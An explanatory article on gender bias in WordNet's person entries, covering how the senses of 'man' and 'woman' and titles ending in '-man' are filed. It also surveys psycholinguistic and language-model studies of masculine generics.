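# Male defaults in WordNet and other lexical taxonomies

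## How WordNet records words for people

WordNet is a database of English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, organized by meaning. It groups words that share a meaning into sets and links the sets, so that a reader or a program can go from "oak" to "tree" and then to "plant". A group of psychologists and linguists under George A. Miller at Princeton University began work on it in 1985 and wrote the entries by hand. Programs use it to pick the right meaning of a word in a text, search documents and estimate how close two words are in meaning.

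Thousands of WordNet's entries are role words, nouns for a person by job, rank, relation or activity. In *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*, McCrae, Zhu and colleagues counted more than 6,600 sets of these words in version 3.1. About nine in ten were neutral, and the rest were split almost evenly between male and female. Sorting English role words this way is hard because a word like "policeman" can mean a male officer or any officer. A male default occurs when speakers or dictionary makers treat the male case as the ordinary or unnamed case of a category of people. It can appear in several parts of a WordNet entry.

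### Origins and sources

Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) recount in *Introduction to WordNet* that the Princeton group at first wanted only an aid for searching a dictionary by concept instead of alphabetically. The project grew into a test of theories about how people store words in memory. Psychologists had usually tested such theories on fifty or a hundred words, and the group wanted to test them on the whole common vocabulary. Few psychologists took up the result. Sampson (2000), reviewing the project's book, found that WordNet's users were mostly computer scientists doing practical work. They had no real alternative, because WordNet was free while the comparable publisher's dictionary was expensive and closely guarded. These users adopted WordNet's categories along with its words, although its makers had designed it as a model of the mind.

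The lexicographers aimed for roughly the coverage of a good college dictionary. Miller and colleagues name two thesauruses that helped them, Robert Chapman's 1977 revision of *Roget's International Thesaurus* and Laurence Urdang's 1978 revision of Rodale's *The Synonym Finder*. Later the lexicographers worked through outside word lists. In the progress report *WordNet*, Miller (1994) lists the vocabulary of COMLEX, a New York University project, as the major source of new entries at a time when the database was growing by about 1,500 sets a month.

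WordNet also drew on running text from the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 samples of American writing, about a million words, that Brown University assembled in 1963 and 1964. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes how annotators went through passages from the corpus word by word and matched each noun, verb, adjective and adverb to its meaning in WordNet. When the right meaning was missing, the annotator left a comment and a lexicographer amended the database. WordNet therefore partly reflects American print of the early 1960s and thesauruses of the 1970s. It is harder to tell how much these sources shaped any single entry, since the entry for "man", for example, does not note its source.

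*WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a database of more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 meanings. Princeton released version 3.0 in 2006 and 3.1 in 2011, and most studies of gender in WordNet use one of these two. Development then moved to an open-source successor, announced in *English WordNet 2019* (McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues, 2019). It starts from the Princeton data and takes corrections through GitHub from contributors around the world. Christiane Fellbaum of Princeton, who edited the book that Sampson reviewed, co-wrote the paper. The project, now called Open English Wordnet, has put out yearly releases, some in the old Princeton file format so that existing programs can use them unchanged. Its 2024 release revised many entries for gender.

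### One entry taken apart

Open English Wordnet lists ten meanings for the noun "man" and two for the verb. The one that comes first is the adult male, and Open English Wordnet stores it in a record with these main parts:

| Part of the record | Content | Sign of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | "man", "adult male" | both |
| Category | noun.person | none |
| Gloss | "an adult person who is male (as opposed to a woman)" | "male", "woman" |
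| Example sentence | "there were two women and six men on the bus" | men set against women |
| Hypernyms | "adult", "male" | "male" |
| Antonym | "woman" | by contrast only |

A lemma is a word or fixed phrase as the database lists it. A sense is one of the meanings listed for a lemma. Each sense has its own identifier, so a program can distinguish "man" meaning an adult male from "man" meaning a chess piece. A synset is a set of lemmas that WordNet treats as sharing one meaning. Miller formally defined a vocabulary as a set of pairs (*f*, *s*), where *f* is a string of letters and *s* is a meaning. A word is ambiguous if its *f* is paired with several *s*, and two words are synonyms if they share the same *s*. For example, "man" and "adult male" share one *s*, and "man" is also paired with eleven others.

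The test for putting two words in a synset is fairly loose. Miller and colleagues require only some context in which swapping one word for the other doesn't change whether the sentence is true. "Policeman" and "police officer" qualify because they can be swapped in a sentence about an unknown officer at the door, though not in one about a particular woman.

A gloss is the short definition attached to a synset. WordNet's designers first expected synonyms alone to identify a meaning, as when {board, plank} is distinguished from {board, committee}. They added glosses only when the database grew and synonyms no longer separated every pair of meanings. They wrote them for readers who already know English and need only to recognise the concept. The glosses therefore leave much to the reader, who may take "a member of a police force" to include officers of any gender or may picture a man.

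### Links to more general words

A hypernym is the more general of two linked synsets, and a hyponym is the more specific. Miller and colleagues count *x* as a hyponym of *y* if native speakers accept the sentence "An *x* is a (kind of) *y*." The relation is one-way and transitive. Each hyponym inherits all the features of the synsets above it and adds at least one of its own.

Most synsets have one hypernym, but some have two or more. A ribbon is a strip of cloth by its make and an adornment by its use, so WordNet files it under both. "Killing", in an example that Sampson picks out, stands under both "termination" and "felony". The adult-male sense of "man" belongs with these cases, since two routes lead from it to "person":

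- man, adult male → adult → person
- man, adult male → male → person

Above "person", the links continue through more general synsets, and McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond note that every noun ends up below "entity". In the example that Miller printed in 1993, "man" links directly to "person", with the gloss "a male person", and "woman" does the same with "a female person". Neither has a second link for gender in that example, so a program would have to parse the English glosses to find it. A link to "male" makes that parsing unnecessary.

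The lowest common subsumer of two synsets is the most specific synset above both. For the adult senses of "man" and "woman", it is "adult", because both are under that synset but only "man" is under "male". Several measures of word similarity use the lowest common subsumer, so moving a synset to a new parent can change a similarity score even if no definition changes.

Words in WordNet inherit features from the broader terms above them, so the height of a link matters. Miller warned of a general tendency to attach features too high. If "wheel" is a part of "vehicle", then sleds inherit wheels, so the lexicographers had to create a synset for "wheeled vehicle". Similarly, if they place a job under "man", every more specific job below it is also classed as male, whoever does the work. A program that looks for such links will treat even a plainly male word as neutral if its link is missing.

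WordNet's hierarchy of people also depends partly on editorial judgments that no test of usage could replace. WordNet has a synset for "bad person", a phrase that few dictionaries would list, and places "offender" and "libertine" under it. According to Sampson, Fellbaum's reason was that these words would otherwise have been sisters of "adventurer", "lover" and "worker".

WordNet's designers tried to keep a word from being its own hyponym. For example, they placed "cat" above "big cat" and "house cat" and gave it no separate sense for the pet, although most people think of the pet first. The 1993 data did not follow this rule for "man", which appeared among the synonyms of "person" and again, lower in the hierarchy, in the synset for adult males.

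WordNet uses a different kind of link to connect a class to a named individual. Miller and Hristea point out in *WordNet Nouns* that "woman" denotes a class while "Rosa Parks" does not, a difference that WordNet had not recorded until then. The adult-male synset now has several hundred hyponyms, which are kinds of men, and seven instances, which are particular men.

### The order of senses

WordNet numbers the senses of a word, traditionally from most to least frequent. According to the manual pages that Debian distributes, the numbering is based on how often each sense occurs in texts that annotators tagged with WordNet senses. Senses that no annotator tagged come last, in arbitrary order.

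In an early count of about 80 passages from the Brown Corpus, the synset for "person", which then included "man", had 144 uses, and the synset for adult males had 139. Among nouns, only "year" came up more often. Miller and colleagues cautioned that such figures "depend critically on the subject matter of the corpus". A gap of five uses is slight evidence of how English speakers in general use a word, and no evidence of how they use it sixty years later, so the order of senses is best read as a record of what the annotators found in those texts.

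### Where gender shows

A synset's record has no field for gender. A program has to infer whether the synset is male, female or neutral from its lemmas, its gloss, its example sentence or a link to the synset "male" or "female". The antonym link is of limited help because it marks two words as opposites without labeling the gender of either.

A synset's lemmas, gloss, examples and gender link can disagree. A lemma may contain a gender marker, such as "-man" or "-woman", while the gloss is neutral. "Policeman", for example, is glossed as a member of a police force. A gloss may use "he" for a person of any gender. An example may put a man in a neutral role; one such sentence proves little, but many would form a pattern. Only the link to "male" or "female" is fully explicit, and it was often missing in the older data. McCrae and colleagues found that Princeton WordNet 3.1 linked just 248 role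 synsets to a gender, 101 to "male" and 147 to "female", and that eight of them were linked to both by mistake. Another 395 had a gender according to their lemmas or gloss but no link.

The surplus of female links is consistent with a male default, in which only the female case gets a label, but doesn't prove one. English has words like "actress" with no exclusively male counterpart, and that alone would lead a careful lexicographer to create more female synsets.

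Linguists say that one member of a pair of opposites is often unmarked, meaning that people assume it unless they hear otherwise. For example, a road is ten miles long, never ten miles short, and the dimension is called "length". The chapter on adjectives in *Introduction to WordNet* explains that the database does not code this distinction because the marked member is supposed to be obvious. It isn't always obvious in words for people. Miller lists "actor" and "actress" among the pairs that inherit the opposition of "man" and "woman", which makes "actor" male. In the data that McCrae and colleagues examined, "actress" was a hyponym of "actor", meaning that an actress is a kind of actor, which makes "actor" neutral. English uses "actor" both ways, but a single sense cannot be both male and neutral.

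A masculine generic is a masculine word, such as "man" or "he", that speakers use for people of any gender. It is one source of male defaults, but a male default can also arise without a masculine word. "Actor", for example, is the neutral name for a category that has a special word for women but none for men.

### Meaning, filing and computing

A word's meaning to the people who use it, its classification in WordNet, and what a program computes from that classification are separate matters. Evidence about one may be of little use in understanding the others.

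Miller held that a lexicographer has to draw a line between what a word means and what people happen to know about the thing it names, and WordNet follows the usual dictionary convention on where to draw it. Sampson, following the philosophers Wittgenstein and Quine, objects that no such line exists, because a fact that people merely observe now may later become part of the definition. If men have held a job for centuries, the lexicographer who writes the gloss for its title must decide whether "male" is part of the meaning or only a fact about the job's history.

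The computed result is often a gender association, a score for how much closer a word is to male words than to female words under a stated measure. The choice of measure matters as much as the entry. One of the deepest chains for people that Miller printed in 1993 runs from "televangelist" through "evangelist", "preacher", "clergyman" and "spiritual leader" to "person". A program that infers gender from the endings of the words above "televangelist" will label it male because the chain includes "clergyman", while a program that looks for the synset "male" will not find it in the chain and will label the word neutral. Neither program measures whether English speakers picture a man when they hear "televangelist".

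## The generic senses of "man"

In Old English, "man" meant a human being of either sex. A male was a *wer* or *wæpman*, and a female was a *wyf* or *wifman*. According to the American Heritage Dictionary's usage note for *man*, "man" displaced *wer* in Middle English and became the usual word for a male, while *wifman* turned into "woman". "Man" also kept its older meaning, so it has since named both human beings in general and males in particular.

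"Woman" never acquired a general sense. WordNet 3.0 lists four senses for it. The entry *woman-n*, in a University of Colorado list of word senses, describes them as a female individual, a wife or girlfriend, a domestic worker, and women as a class. One of its examples for the class sense is "In this painting, woman is symbolized by the moon, and man by the sun." Here "man" means men as a class, but WordNet has no such sense for the word. In WordNet, "man" as the name of a class covers everybody.

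### Neutral by convention

People who defend the generic "man" usually argue that words mean what their users agree they mean. Writers have used "man" for humanity for more than a thousand years and readers know it, so on this view a phrase like "man's quest for peace" leaves nobody out.

There is some evidence that skilled writers agree. The dictionary has a Usage Panel of nearly 200 scholars, journalists, creative writers and others who work with language, and the panel votes on sample sentences. In 2004, 79 percent accepted a sentence that contrasted "early man" with "modern man", and 75 percent accepted one in which "man learned to use tools". "Manmade" was accepted by 87 percent, almost the same share as in 1988. Resistance to the verb weakened, with 56 percent rejecting a sentence about members of the League of Women Voters "manning" a registration desk in 1988 and 26 percent rejecting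 it in 2004.

The panel was less accepting of the plural, and only 48 percent approved of "Men learned to use tools more than ten thousand years ago". The editors suspect that the plural makes people think of actual men. If "human" were one of the meanings of "man", it is hard to see why a plural ending should lower approval by 27 points. The votes also measure whether a sentence is acceptable, and a panelist can accept a sentence about early man while picturing a male.

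Charlotte Stopes, a British suffragist, argued in 1908 that "man" always included women when there was a penalty to incur and excluded them when there was a privilege to confer. In 1973 the sociologists Schneider and Hacker examined the generic "man" in introductory sociology textbooks and the images it called up. In *Gender and the Canadian Introductory Sociology Textbook*, Nett (1981) quotes a footnote from a 1979 textbook by Alexander Himelfarb and James Richardson, who explain that they sometimes write "man" to follow the conventions of English grammar, and at other times "because women have not entered very much into sociological or social thought". The footnote shows why the usage bothered people, since "man" in the same book sometimes means everyone and sometimes means only men, and readers have to work out which.

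*Guidelines for Non-Sexist Use of Language*, which draws on the philosopher Janice Moulton's essay "The Myth of the Neutral 'Man'", goes further and holds that every generic use of "man" or "he" is a problem, even when the meaning is clear. Whether that is right depends largely on how readers interpret these words, which psychologists have been testing since the 1970s.

### What people picture

The argument that "man" is generic by convention is about what writers mean by the word, but the experiments tested what readers and listeners understand. A writer can follow the convention and still leave readers picturing a man.

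Hamilton (1988), in *Using masculine generics*, tested whether masculine generics affect even the person who uses them. She had college students complete sentence fragments about a person in general, such as a pedestrian about to cross a street, using either masculine or unbiased generics. The students then described the person they had imagined and gave that person a first name. Those who had used masculine generics showed more male bias. Overall, the students imagined men about twice as often as women and were two and a half times as likely to choose a masculine name.

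The largest test so far was in German, where most words for people have a masculine and a feminine form and the masculine plural doubles as the generic. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2001 experiment by Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun, who asked 90 people to name celebrities in categories such as politicians and singers and varied only the form of the noun. Participants thought the study was about their knowledge of the media. Those who read the masculine generic named fewer women, by 0.59 of a standard deviation, but the sample was so small that the true effect could have been anywhere between 0.14 and 1.04. The 2024 study found the effect again with 2,697 participants in twelve laboratories, even after allowing for each participant's sex and for the share of women that participants believed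 each category to contain. The second check matters because someone who has mostly seen male politicians on television will name male politicians however the question is worded.

Brohmer and colleagues also included a neutralized wording as a control. Their main comparison pooled this wording with the masculine generic and set the two against three forms that visibly include women, such as the equivalent of "female and male politicians". Responses to the inclusive forms included more women. This suggests that removing the masculine form may have less effect than mentioning women explicitly, but the pooled comparison can't show whether a neutral word is better than a masculine one.

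*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) summarizes a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues that gives some indication of how far this applies to English. English, French and German speakers read about groups such as social workers, then judged whether a continuation that mentioned, for example, women made sense. English speakers followed job stereotypes, so they assumed beauticians were female and politicians male. French and German speakers followed the grammar and took a masculine plural to mean men, even for jobs associated with women. A masculine form can therefore lead readers to think of men even when their stereotypes suggest women. Most English job nouns aren't marked as masculine, but "man" is, which makes it more like the French and German nouns than like "beautician".

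Some studies found little or no male bias. Redl and colleagues (2018), in *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn 'his' across stereotype contexts*, tracked the eyes of Dutch readers and found no male bias from a generic "his". A follow-up with improved materials, *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, did find one, but only in men, only where the context suggested neither sex, and only in the earliest moments of reading. The bias did not appear when participants judged the same sentences explicitly. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, mentions another null result, by Cole and colleagues, but concludes from a survey of the field that descriptions with masculine generics evoke male images more often than female ones.

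The experiments as a whole count against the claim that the generic is neutral in practice, but they don't establish that every use misleads. The Dutch results in particular suggest that many readers understand the general meaning without much trouble. Most of these experiments tested pronouns or the job nouns of other languages, so applying them to the English noun "man" means reasoning by analogy, though a fairly close one.

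People also default to men when no masculine word is present, which is a harder problem for critics of the word. Davis Merritt and Kok (1995) gave participants a story with no gendered pronouns about a character with a gender-neutral name, and about 75 percent labelled the character male. In an experiment by Boyce and colleagues (2019), people who continued a story about a baker wrote "she" only around 30 percent of the time, although a separate group estimated that 49 percent of bakers are women. In *Anonymously male*, Bailey and LaFrance (2016) report that people asked to pick a typical human more often pick a man.

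*Is Man the Measure of All Things?* (Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio, 2019) treats all this as one phenomenon, androcentrism, in which men serve as the gender-neutral standard and women count as a special case. Its examples include generic "he" and the use of male images and male research participants to stand for everyone. If this account is right, generic "man" may be as much a symptom of androcentrism as a cause of it, and replacing the word with "person" would remove only part of the bias. The German replication, in which neutral wording had little effect, fits that view.

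### What language models have picked up

Language models learn which words fit where from large amounts of text, so they can be used to look for the same asymmetry in writing. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) took sentences from 700 general novels and 336 works of science fiction, mostly from the twentieth century. They hid "man", "woman" or "person", singular or plural, and used the model RoBERTa to predict the five most likely words for the gap. A second model then sorted the predictions by gender.

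In general fiction, RoBERTa replaced a hidden "woman" with a masculine word 16.8 percent of the time, and a hidden "man" with a feminine word 8.2 percent of the time. It replaced a hidden "person" or "people" with a masculine word 14.9 percent of the time and a feminine word 7.5 percent of the time. The novelist Pat Cadigan wrote of "the person who had invented brain sockets", who is a woman in the book. With "person" hidden, RoBERTa guessed "man", and none of its five candidates was feminine. This fits the finding of Bailey, Williams and Cimpian in *Based on billions of words on the internet* (2022) that the concept of a person in English web text favours men.

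One result fits poorly with the idea that "man" is uniquely close to "human". RoBERTa replaced "man" with a neutral word in 27.7 percent of cases and "woman" almost as often, in 24.2 percent. Liu and colleagues argue that "person" replaces "man" in phrases that count or rank, like "the first man who", and "woman" in phrases that sort people into types, like "the sort of woman who". They illustrate this contrast with twelve sentences they chose themselves, so it is plausible but still needs to be checked with counts.

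In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) study far more than words for people. They compared concreteness ratings for some 100,000 English words and phrases with the terms' gender associations in twelve language models. Terms with more masculine associations tended to be more abstract. On a scale from 1 for abstract to 5 for concrete, the most feminine tenth averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The average correlation was −0.174, so gender association accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in concreteness. For single words, the pattern held when they excluded nouns for people and words that are gendered by definition.

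Guilbeault and Desikan distinguish abstractness from generality. "Animal" is a very general word that people rate as concrete, while "string theory" is a narrow one that people rate as abstract. WordNet's hierarchy is built on generality, so a word's abstractness is weak evidence of where it belongs, including whether "man" should be high up, close to "person". Guilbeault and Desikan also collected millions of online images for the same vocabulary and found that the pictures for concepts with masculine associations showed a wider variety of objects. This finding is more relevant because it is roughly what one would expect if, as the psychologists Bailey and Leshin have argued, people represent women as women and men as people in general.

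Chatbots also use masculine generics. Doyen and Todirascu gave six language models everyday requests in French that referred to no particular person. About 28 percent of the replies used a masculine generic when the request contained none, rising to about 79 percent when the request contained one.

### Three senses in two branches

WordNet splits the general meaning of "man" into three, where the American Heritage Dictionary has two. These are the synsets in Open English Wordnet:

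| Meaning of "man" | Other lemmas | Category | Hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|
| any human being | none | noun.person | "person" |
| a member of the human species | "homo", "human being", "human" | noun.animal | "hominid" |
| all living humans | "world", "human race", "humanity", "humankind", "human beings", "humans", "mankind" | noun.animal | the species synset, and one other |

The sense of "man" for any human being has an unusual gloss, "the generic use of the word to refer to any human being", which describes a way of using the word rather than the thing it refers to. Its example is "it was every man for himself". The lexicographers had little choice, because any description of the thing would have repeated the definition of "person". WordNet still lists this sense as a kind of person, which is hard to justify by its own rules because generic "man" is a synonym of "person" and adds no feature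 to it.

WordNet places the species sense of "man" in its branch for animals. The synset *homo, human, human being, man* is under "hominid", and below it are *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis*, *Homo sapiens* and "Rhodesian man", a name that contains the generic "man". The gloss defines members by superior intelligence, articulate speech and erect carriage, and doesn't mention sex.

This is also the only place where the database lists the noun "human". A program that looks up synonyms for this neutral word will therefore get "man" but not "person", which is in another branch. The two branches meet only at "organism", so any similarity measure that counts links will place "person" and "human" fairly far apart.

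The sense for all living humans has two example sentences, "all the world loves a lover" and "she always used 'humankind' because 'mankind' seemed to slight the women". The second records an objection to the masculine generic in an entry that itself lists "mankind". It is also a strange example for a synset, because swapping the two supposed synonyms would turn the sentence into nonsense. Human readers can learn from it that some people avoid "mankind", but a program that uses only the lemmas and links will treat the two words as equivalent.

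WordNet can mark how people use a word. For example, a link labels the "husband or boyfriend" sense of "man" as colloquial. None of the three generic senses is labeled as dated or disputed, although most dictionary users would probably find such a label more useful.

The order of these senses also matters. The Visual Thesaurus entry for *man*, which follows WordNet's wording, lists the sense for any human being third, after the adult male and the member of the armed forces, and the sense for all living humans last among the nouns. A program that always takes the first sense of a word will interpret "man" in "every man for himself" as an adult male.

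### When "man" was a synonym of "person"

WordNet used to arrange the senses of "man" quite differently. In the version researchers used in the mid-1990s, the top synset for people held seven words: "person", "individual", "someone", "man", "mortal", "human" and "soul". "Man" also appeared in five other noun synsets, including those for the species, all humans and the adult male.

"Person" is the hypernym of "woman" and of every role word, so when WordNet listed "man" as a synonym of "person", all of these words had "man" above them. Anyone who followed the links upward from "woman" would have learned that a woman is a kind of man. That fails WordNet's own test for hyponyms. Speakers accept that a woman is a kind of person, but hardly anyone would accept that a woman is a kind of man, even someone who writes about "early man". "Man" can replace "person" in some sentences, which was enough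 to make them synonyms in WordNet, but it can't replace "person" in the "is a kind of" sentences that define the hierarchy.

By version 3.0, published in 2006, this synset no longer included "man" or "human", and it had gained "somebody". Infoplease's copy of 3.0 lists "person", "individual", "someone", "somebody", "mortal" and "soul", and Linked Data Fragments' *Matches in WordNet 3.1 for { ?s ?p ?o. }* lists the same six words for version 3.1.

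After the move, women, nurses and bakers no longer had the word "man" above them. Programs that treated words in the same synset as near equivalents could no longer connect "man" with "person" by their shared synset and had to follow a link instead. The move also brought "man" closer to the rule that a word should not be its own hyponym, since its generic and adult male senses are now both below "person" and neither is above the other.

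That tidier arrangement leaves generic "man" with no hyponyms, so WordNet's synset for "any human being" now has no human beings under it, neither women nor adult males. The database records that the generic sense exists but no longer records what it covers, which is what people argue about. Still, the change was an improvement because it removed thousands of false implications about women, even though it left the question unanswered.

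Removing "human" from the synonyms of "person" is harder to defend. Most speakers would look for it there, and the change left a neutral word with "man" as its synonym.

### Can readers keep the senses apart?

There are good reasons to list the generic sense of "man" separately. It is real and older than the male sense, and ordinary dictionaries list it too. A lexicographer who deleted it because it is unfair would be misreporting English. Anyone who works with older texts needs it, because a program without it would have to treat "the rights of man" as the rights of males. Redl and colleagues describe masculine generics as ambiguous between a general and a male reading, and dictionaries handle ambiguity by listing separate senses.

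The objection to separate entries is that they imply a reader picks one meaning and drops the other. This is true of "man" as a chess piece, since nobody who reads about men on a board pictures adult males. But the experiments suggest that readers of the generic "man" still tend to think of men even when they know the writer means everyone, so the general sense keeps some of the male meaning.

Liu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to limit their test to references to specific people by removing sentences in which "man" meant mankind. Three language models labelled 4,928 sentences, five times each, and the majority label was used. The sentences that remained included "the last man in the world" and "there's a limit to what one man can do". In both, RoBERTa's first choice for the gap left by "man" was "person". A man who says either sentence about himself may mean a human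 or a male, and it would be true both ways. He has no reason to decide which he means, and may not have done so.

The separate entry therefore seems right as a record of what "man" can mean, but unreliable for sorting actual sentences by sense. This matters because WordNet uses counts from such sorting to order its senses. In the early count from the Brown Corpus, the synset for "person" led the one for adult males by only five uses, so the adult male sense would have ranked first if the annotators had decided three doubtful cases of "man" the other way.

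## Work senses and job titles ending in "-man"

Besides its general senses, "man" has three senses in Princeton WordNet that name a person by work or service, and "woman" has one. Several websites reproduce the Princeton data, among them AudioEnglish for "man" and wordfinder.cafe's *Woman*. These are the four synsets:

| Sense | Lemmas | Gloss | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" in the armed forces | "serviceman", "military man", "man", "military personnel" | "someone who serves in the armed forces; a member of a military force" | "skilled worker" |
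| "man" under someone's orders | "man" | "a male subordinate" | "subordinate" |
| "man" as a valet | "man", "valet", "valet de chambre", "gentleman", "gentleman's gentleman" | "a manservant who acts as a personal attendant to his employer" | "body servant", "manservant" |
| "woman" as a cleaner | "woman", "charwoman", "char", "cleaning woman", "cleaning lady" | "a human female employed to do housework" | "cleaner" |

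Only the valet has a hypernym that names a gender. The glosses for the subordinate and the cleaner mention a gender, but their hypernyms do not. In a file of WordNet paths from Washington University in St. Louis, the path to the subordinate sense of "man" runs from "person" through "worker", "assistant" and "subordinate" without passing through "male". Vocabulary.com's entry for *charwoman* gives "cleaner" as the only hypernym.

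The synset for members of the armed forces has a neutral gloss, but three of its four lemmas are masculine. HyperDic's entry for *serviceman* lists fourteen narrower synsets, including officers, conscripts, veterans and noncombatants. The noncombatant gloss mentions chaplains and surgeons, so a woman who works as an army surgeon is a kind of "man" in this hierarchy. By version 3.0, the Princeton editors had removed "man" from the synset for "person", so WordNet no longer classed women in general as a kind of "man", but it still classed women in the armed forces that way.

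The American Heritage Dictionary gives the military sense only for the plural, "men", and only for enlisted personnel, as in "officers and men", but WordNet files "military officer" under "man". An early version of WordNet that St-Onge (1995) reproduces had "man" in a synset with "soldier", which is closer to how people use the word. Open English Wordnet now limits the sense to men and has a separate one for women.

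WordNet includes "cleaner" as a sense of "woman", illustrated by a sentence about a writer who has a woman in for four hours a day. The University of Colorado's *woman-n; 5 Senses* calls this use somewhat archaic, and WordWeb Online's *woman* labels it informal. WordNet 3.0 still lists it third of the word's four senses, ahead of women as a class, but this is weak evidence of how common the use is because of how WordNet orders senses. Open English Wordnet no longer lists the cleaner sense under "woman".

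Some of the difference between *man* and *woman* comes from WordNet rather than from English. Dictionary.com's entry for *woman* has three work senses: a female employee or representative, a housekeeper, and, historically, a female attendant to a lady of rank. The attendant sense is fairly close to the valet sense of *man*, and Princeton WordNet could have included it. The case for including the representative sense is weaker, because *woman* in "A woman from the real estate agency called" can just mean an adult female, whereas *man* in "his man in Havana" means more than an adult male who is in Havana.

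McCrae and colleagues found the same kind of gap in titles of nobility. "Viscount" had two senses, a British peer and a count's son or younger brother. "Viscountess" had only one, the wife or widow of a viscount, even though either kind of viscount could have a wife.

### Four ways to misfile a title

McCrae and colleagues reviewed the gendered role words in Open English Wordnet, most of them inherited from Princeton WordNet, and sorted the problems into four patterns.

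WordNet glosses "actress" as "a female actor", but AudioEnglish's copy of the entry, *Actress*, shows only one hypernym, the synset for "actor", which WordNet defines as a theatrical performer. Because that hypernym isn't gendered, "starlet", "tragedienne" and "leading lady", which are all kinds of actress, can't inherit a gender through "actress" either. McCrae and colleagues counted a word as explicitly gendered if its gloss contained a gendered term or if all the lemmas in its synset were gendered.

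WordNet classes a policewoman as a kind of policeman. *Policewoman* gives the hypernym as the synset "officer, police officer, policeman" and the gloss as "a woman policeman". "Meter maid" is listed as a kind of policewoman, so it is also a kind of policeman. *Policeman* gives the hypernym as "law officer, lawman, peace officer", which makes a policewoman a kind of lawman too. No synset in this chain refers specifically to male officers.

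**Male and female forms listed as synonyms.** *Alumna* shows a single synset with the lemmas "alum", "alumna", "alumnus", "grad" and "graduate", and a gloss about a person who has received a degree. McCrae and colleagues object that these are not true synonyms, because "alumnus" cannot replace "alumna" in a sentence. Under the Princeton group's looser test, "graduate" is a synonym of either word, but "alumnus" and "alumna" are synonyms of each other only if the speaker uses "alumnus" for graduates of any gender. The synset therefore depends on a masculine generic.

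"Trophy wife" is correctly filed. *Trophy Wife* gives its hypernym as "wife", which makes its gender clear. However, "trophy husband" was missing, though the Cambridge Dictionary includes it. Such an absence is a fault only if English has the missing word. McCrae and colleagues searched other dictionaries and collections of text and found no documented female form of "hodman", a labourer who carries bricks, although a woman could do the job.

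These patterns cause different problems. The entry for "actress" omits a true fact that a program can recover from the gloss. The entry for "policewoman" implies something that most speakers would reject. The entry for "alumna" is the hardest to repair automatically, because the gloss is neutral and only the word's Latin ending indicates its gender.

### Labelling entries by their glosses

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreeable, Slovenly, Honest and Un-named Women?*, measured how often titles in WordNet 3.0 have a gendered ending but a neutral meaning. They were studying gender bias in textbooks and exam questions, and included WordNet because so many language programs use it.

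Zhu and colleagues counted entries, each of which is one word or phrase in one sense. WordNet has 227,733 entries, and 21,463 belong to its category for people. The researchers first set aside 8,652 proper nouns, mostly the names of famous people and fictional characters, which left 12,811.

They then ran each gloss through a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find its main noun. The main noun in "a man skilled in equitation", the gloss of "horseman", is "man". If the main noun or a word modifying it was on a list of plainly male or female words, they labeled the entry male or female to match. "Actress" was labeled female because "female" modifies "actor" in its gloss.

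Some entries could be labelled only through another entry used in their gloss. "Roughrider", for example, is "a horseman skilled at breaking wild horses to the saddle". Once "horseman" had a male label, the program could give "roughrider" the same one. It repeated this step until it found no more male or female entries, and Zhu and colleagues labelled the rest as neutral. This produced 592 male entries, 726 female entries and 11,493 neutral ones.

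"Neutral" here means only that the program found no sign of gender, not that the word applies to everyone. The program labeled "needlewoman" neutral because its gloss is "someone who makes or mends dresses". The word lists also involve judgment. Zhu and colleagues put "actor" among the male nouns for the textbooks, but a later paper by McCrae and colleagues, including Zhu, assumed that titles ending in "-er" or "-or" are generally neutral.

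Zhu and colleagues next picked out the entries that end in a gender marker or in "-person", including phrases such as "rich man":

| Ending | Male gloss | Female gloss | Neutral gloss | Total | Share neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-man" | 79 | 0 | 303 | 382 | 79% |
| "-woman" | 0 | 61 | 16 | 77 | 21% |
| "-person" | 0 | 0 | 113 | 113 | 100% |

Job titles ending in "-man" have nearly four gender-neutral glosses for every male one, while those ending in "-woman" have nearly four female glosses for every neutral one. The odds of a neutral gloss are about 15 times as high for "-man" as for "-woman", a statistically significant difference.

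### Titles without a counterpart

The same entries can be grouped by which of the three forms WordNet has for each title:

| Forms in WordNet | Titles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "-man" only | 310 | "mailman", "fisherman" |
| "-woman" only | 12 | "charwoman", "kept woman" |
| "-person" only | 85 | "stateless person", "sick person" |
| "-man" and "-woman" | 47 | "policeman", "policewoman" |
| "-man" and "-person" | 10 | "layman", "layperson" |
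| "-woman" and "-person" | 3 | "slovenly woman", "slovenly person" |
| All three | 15 | "chairman", "chairwoman", "chairperson" |

Of the 382 entries ending in "-man", 320 have no "-woman" form, while only 15 of the 77 entries ending in "-woman" have no "-man" form. Zhu and colleagues focus on the smaller group of entries whose gloss is also gendered, in which 52 male entries lack a "-woman" form and 14 female entries lack a "-man" form.

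The two groups differ in content as well as size. Most of the titles that exist only in "-man" are jobs, such as "artilleryman" and "yardman". Of the 12 that exist only in "-woman", five are jobs, and all five involve cleaning, washing, sewing or helping children across the road. Most of the others describe a woman's character or her relations with men, such as "foolish woman", "loose woman" and "honest woman". WordNet defines an "honest woman" as a wife who has married the man she was living with. The three with a "-person" form but no "-man" form are "disagreeable woman", "slovenly woman" and "unpleasant woman". "Rich man" and "wealthy man" have a "-person" form but no "-woman" form.

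These contrasts rest on very few entries, some of them duplicates. "Rich man" and "wealthy man" have the same gloss, as do "disagreeable woman" and "unpleasant woman". Counting each gloss once leaves one kind of man and two kinds of woman to compare.

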